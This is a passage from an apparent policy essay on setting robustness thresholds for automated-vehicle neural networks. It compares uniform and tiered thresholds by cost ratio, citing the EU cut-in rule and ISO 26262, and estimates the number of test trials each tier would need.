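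Separate thresholds for each action don't prevent this kind of manipulation, since they depend on the same disturbance set. An authority can help prevent it by choosing the disturbances itself and weighting them by how often they occur in the operational design domain, as the JRC recommends for simulated scenarios. It can also require the vehicle to reach the threshold for each severity or type of disturbance separately, so that good results in mild noise can't offset poor ones in fog.

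The case for a uniform threshold is weaker because regulators can also enforce thresholds that vary with the situation. The EU's cut-in rule already does this. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, an ordinary automated vehicle must avoid the collision if it has at least 1.64 seconds before impact. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, who could fall if it braked hard, the minimum is 3.63 seconds. An inspector can check both values because the regulation publishes the formula and its inputs.

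ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in vehicle electronics, is another precedent. It sorts hazards into four classes by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. For random hardware failures, its suggested target for the highest class is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times stricter than the target for the next class down.

A robustness requirement could work similarly, with a few published classes based on the cost ratio, which is the cost of an error divided by the cost of the fallback. Actions with a ratio of up to 20 could share a 95 percent threshold, those up to 1,000 could need 99.9 percent, and those up to 100,000 could need 99.999 percent. The authority, not the manufacturer, would assign each situation to a class. This would keep most of the simplicity of a single number while applying the strictest threshold to decisions near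 pedestrians.

Establishing the highest class's 99.999 percent for one scene with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Each trial on a recorded scene requires only one run of the network, so a graphics processor that completes 1,000 runs a second would need five minutes. A manufacturer could therefore test thousands of pedestrian scenes at this level.
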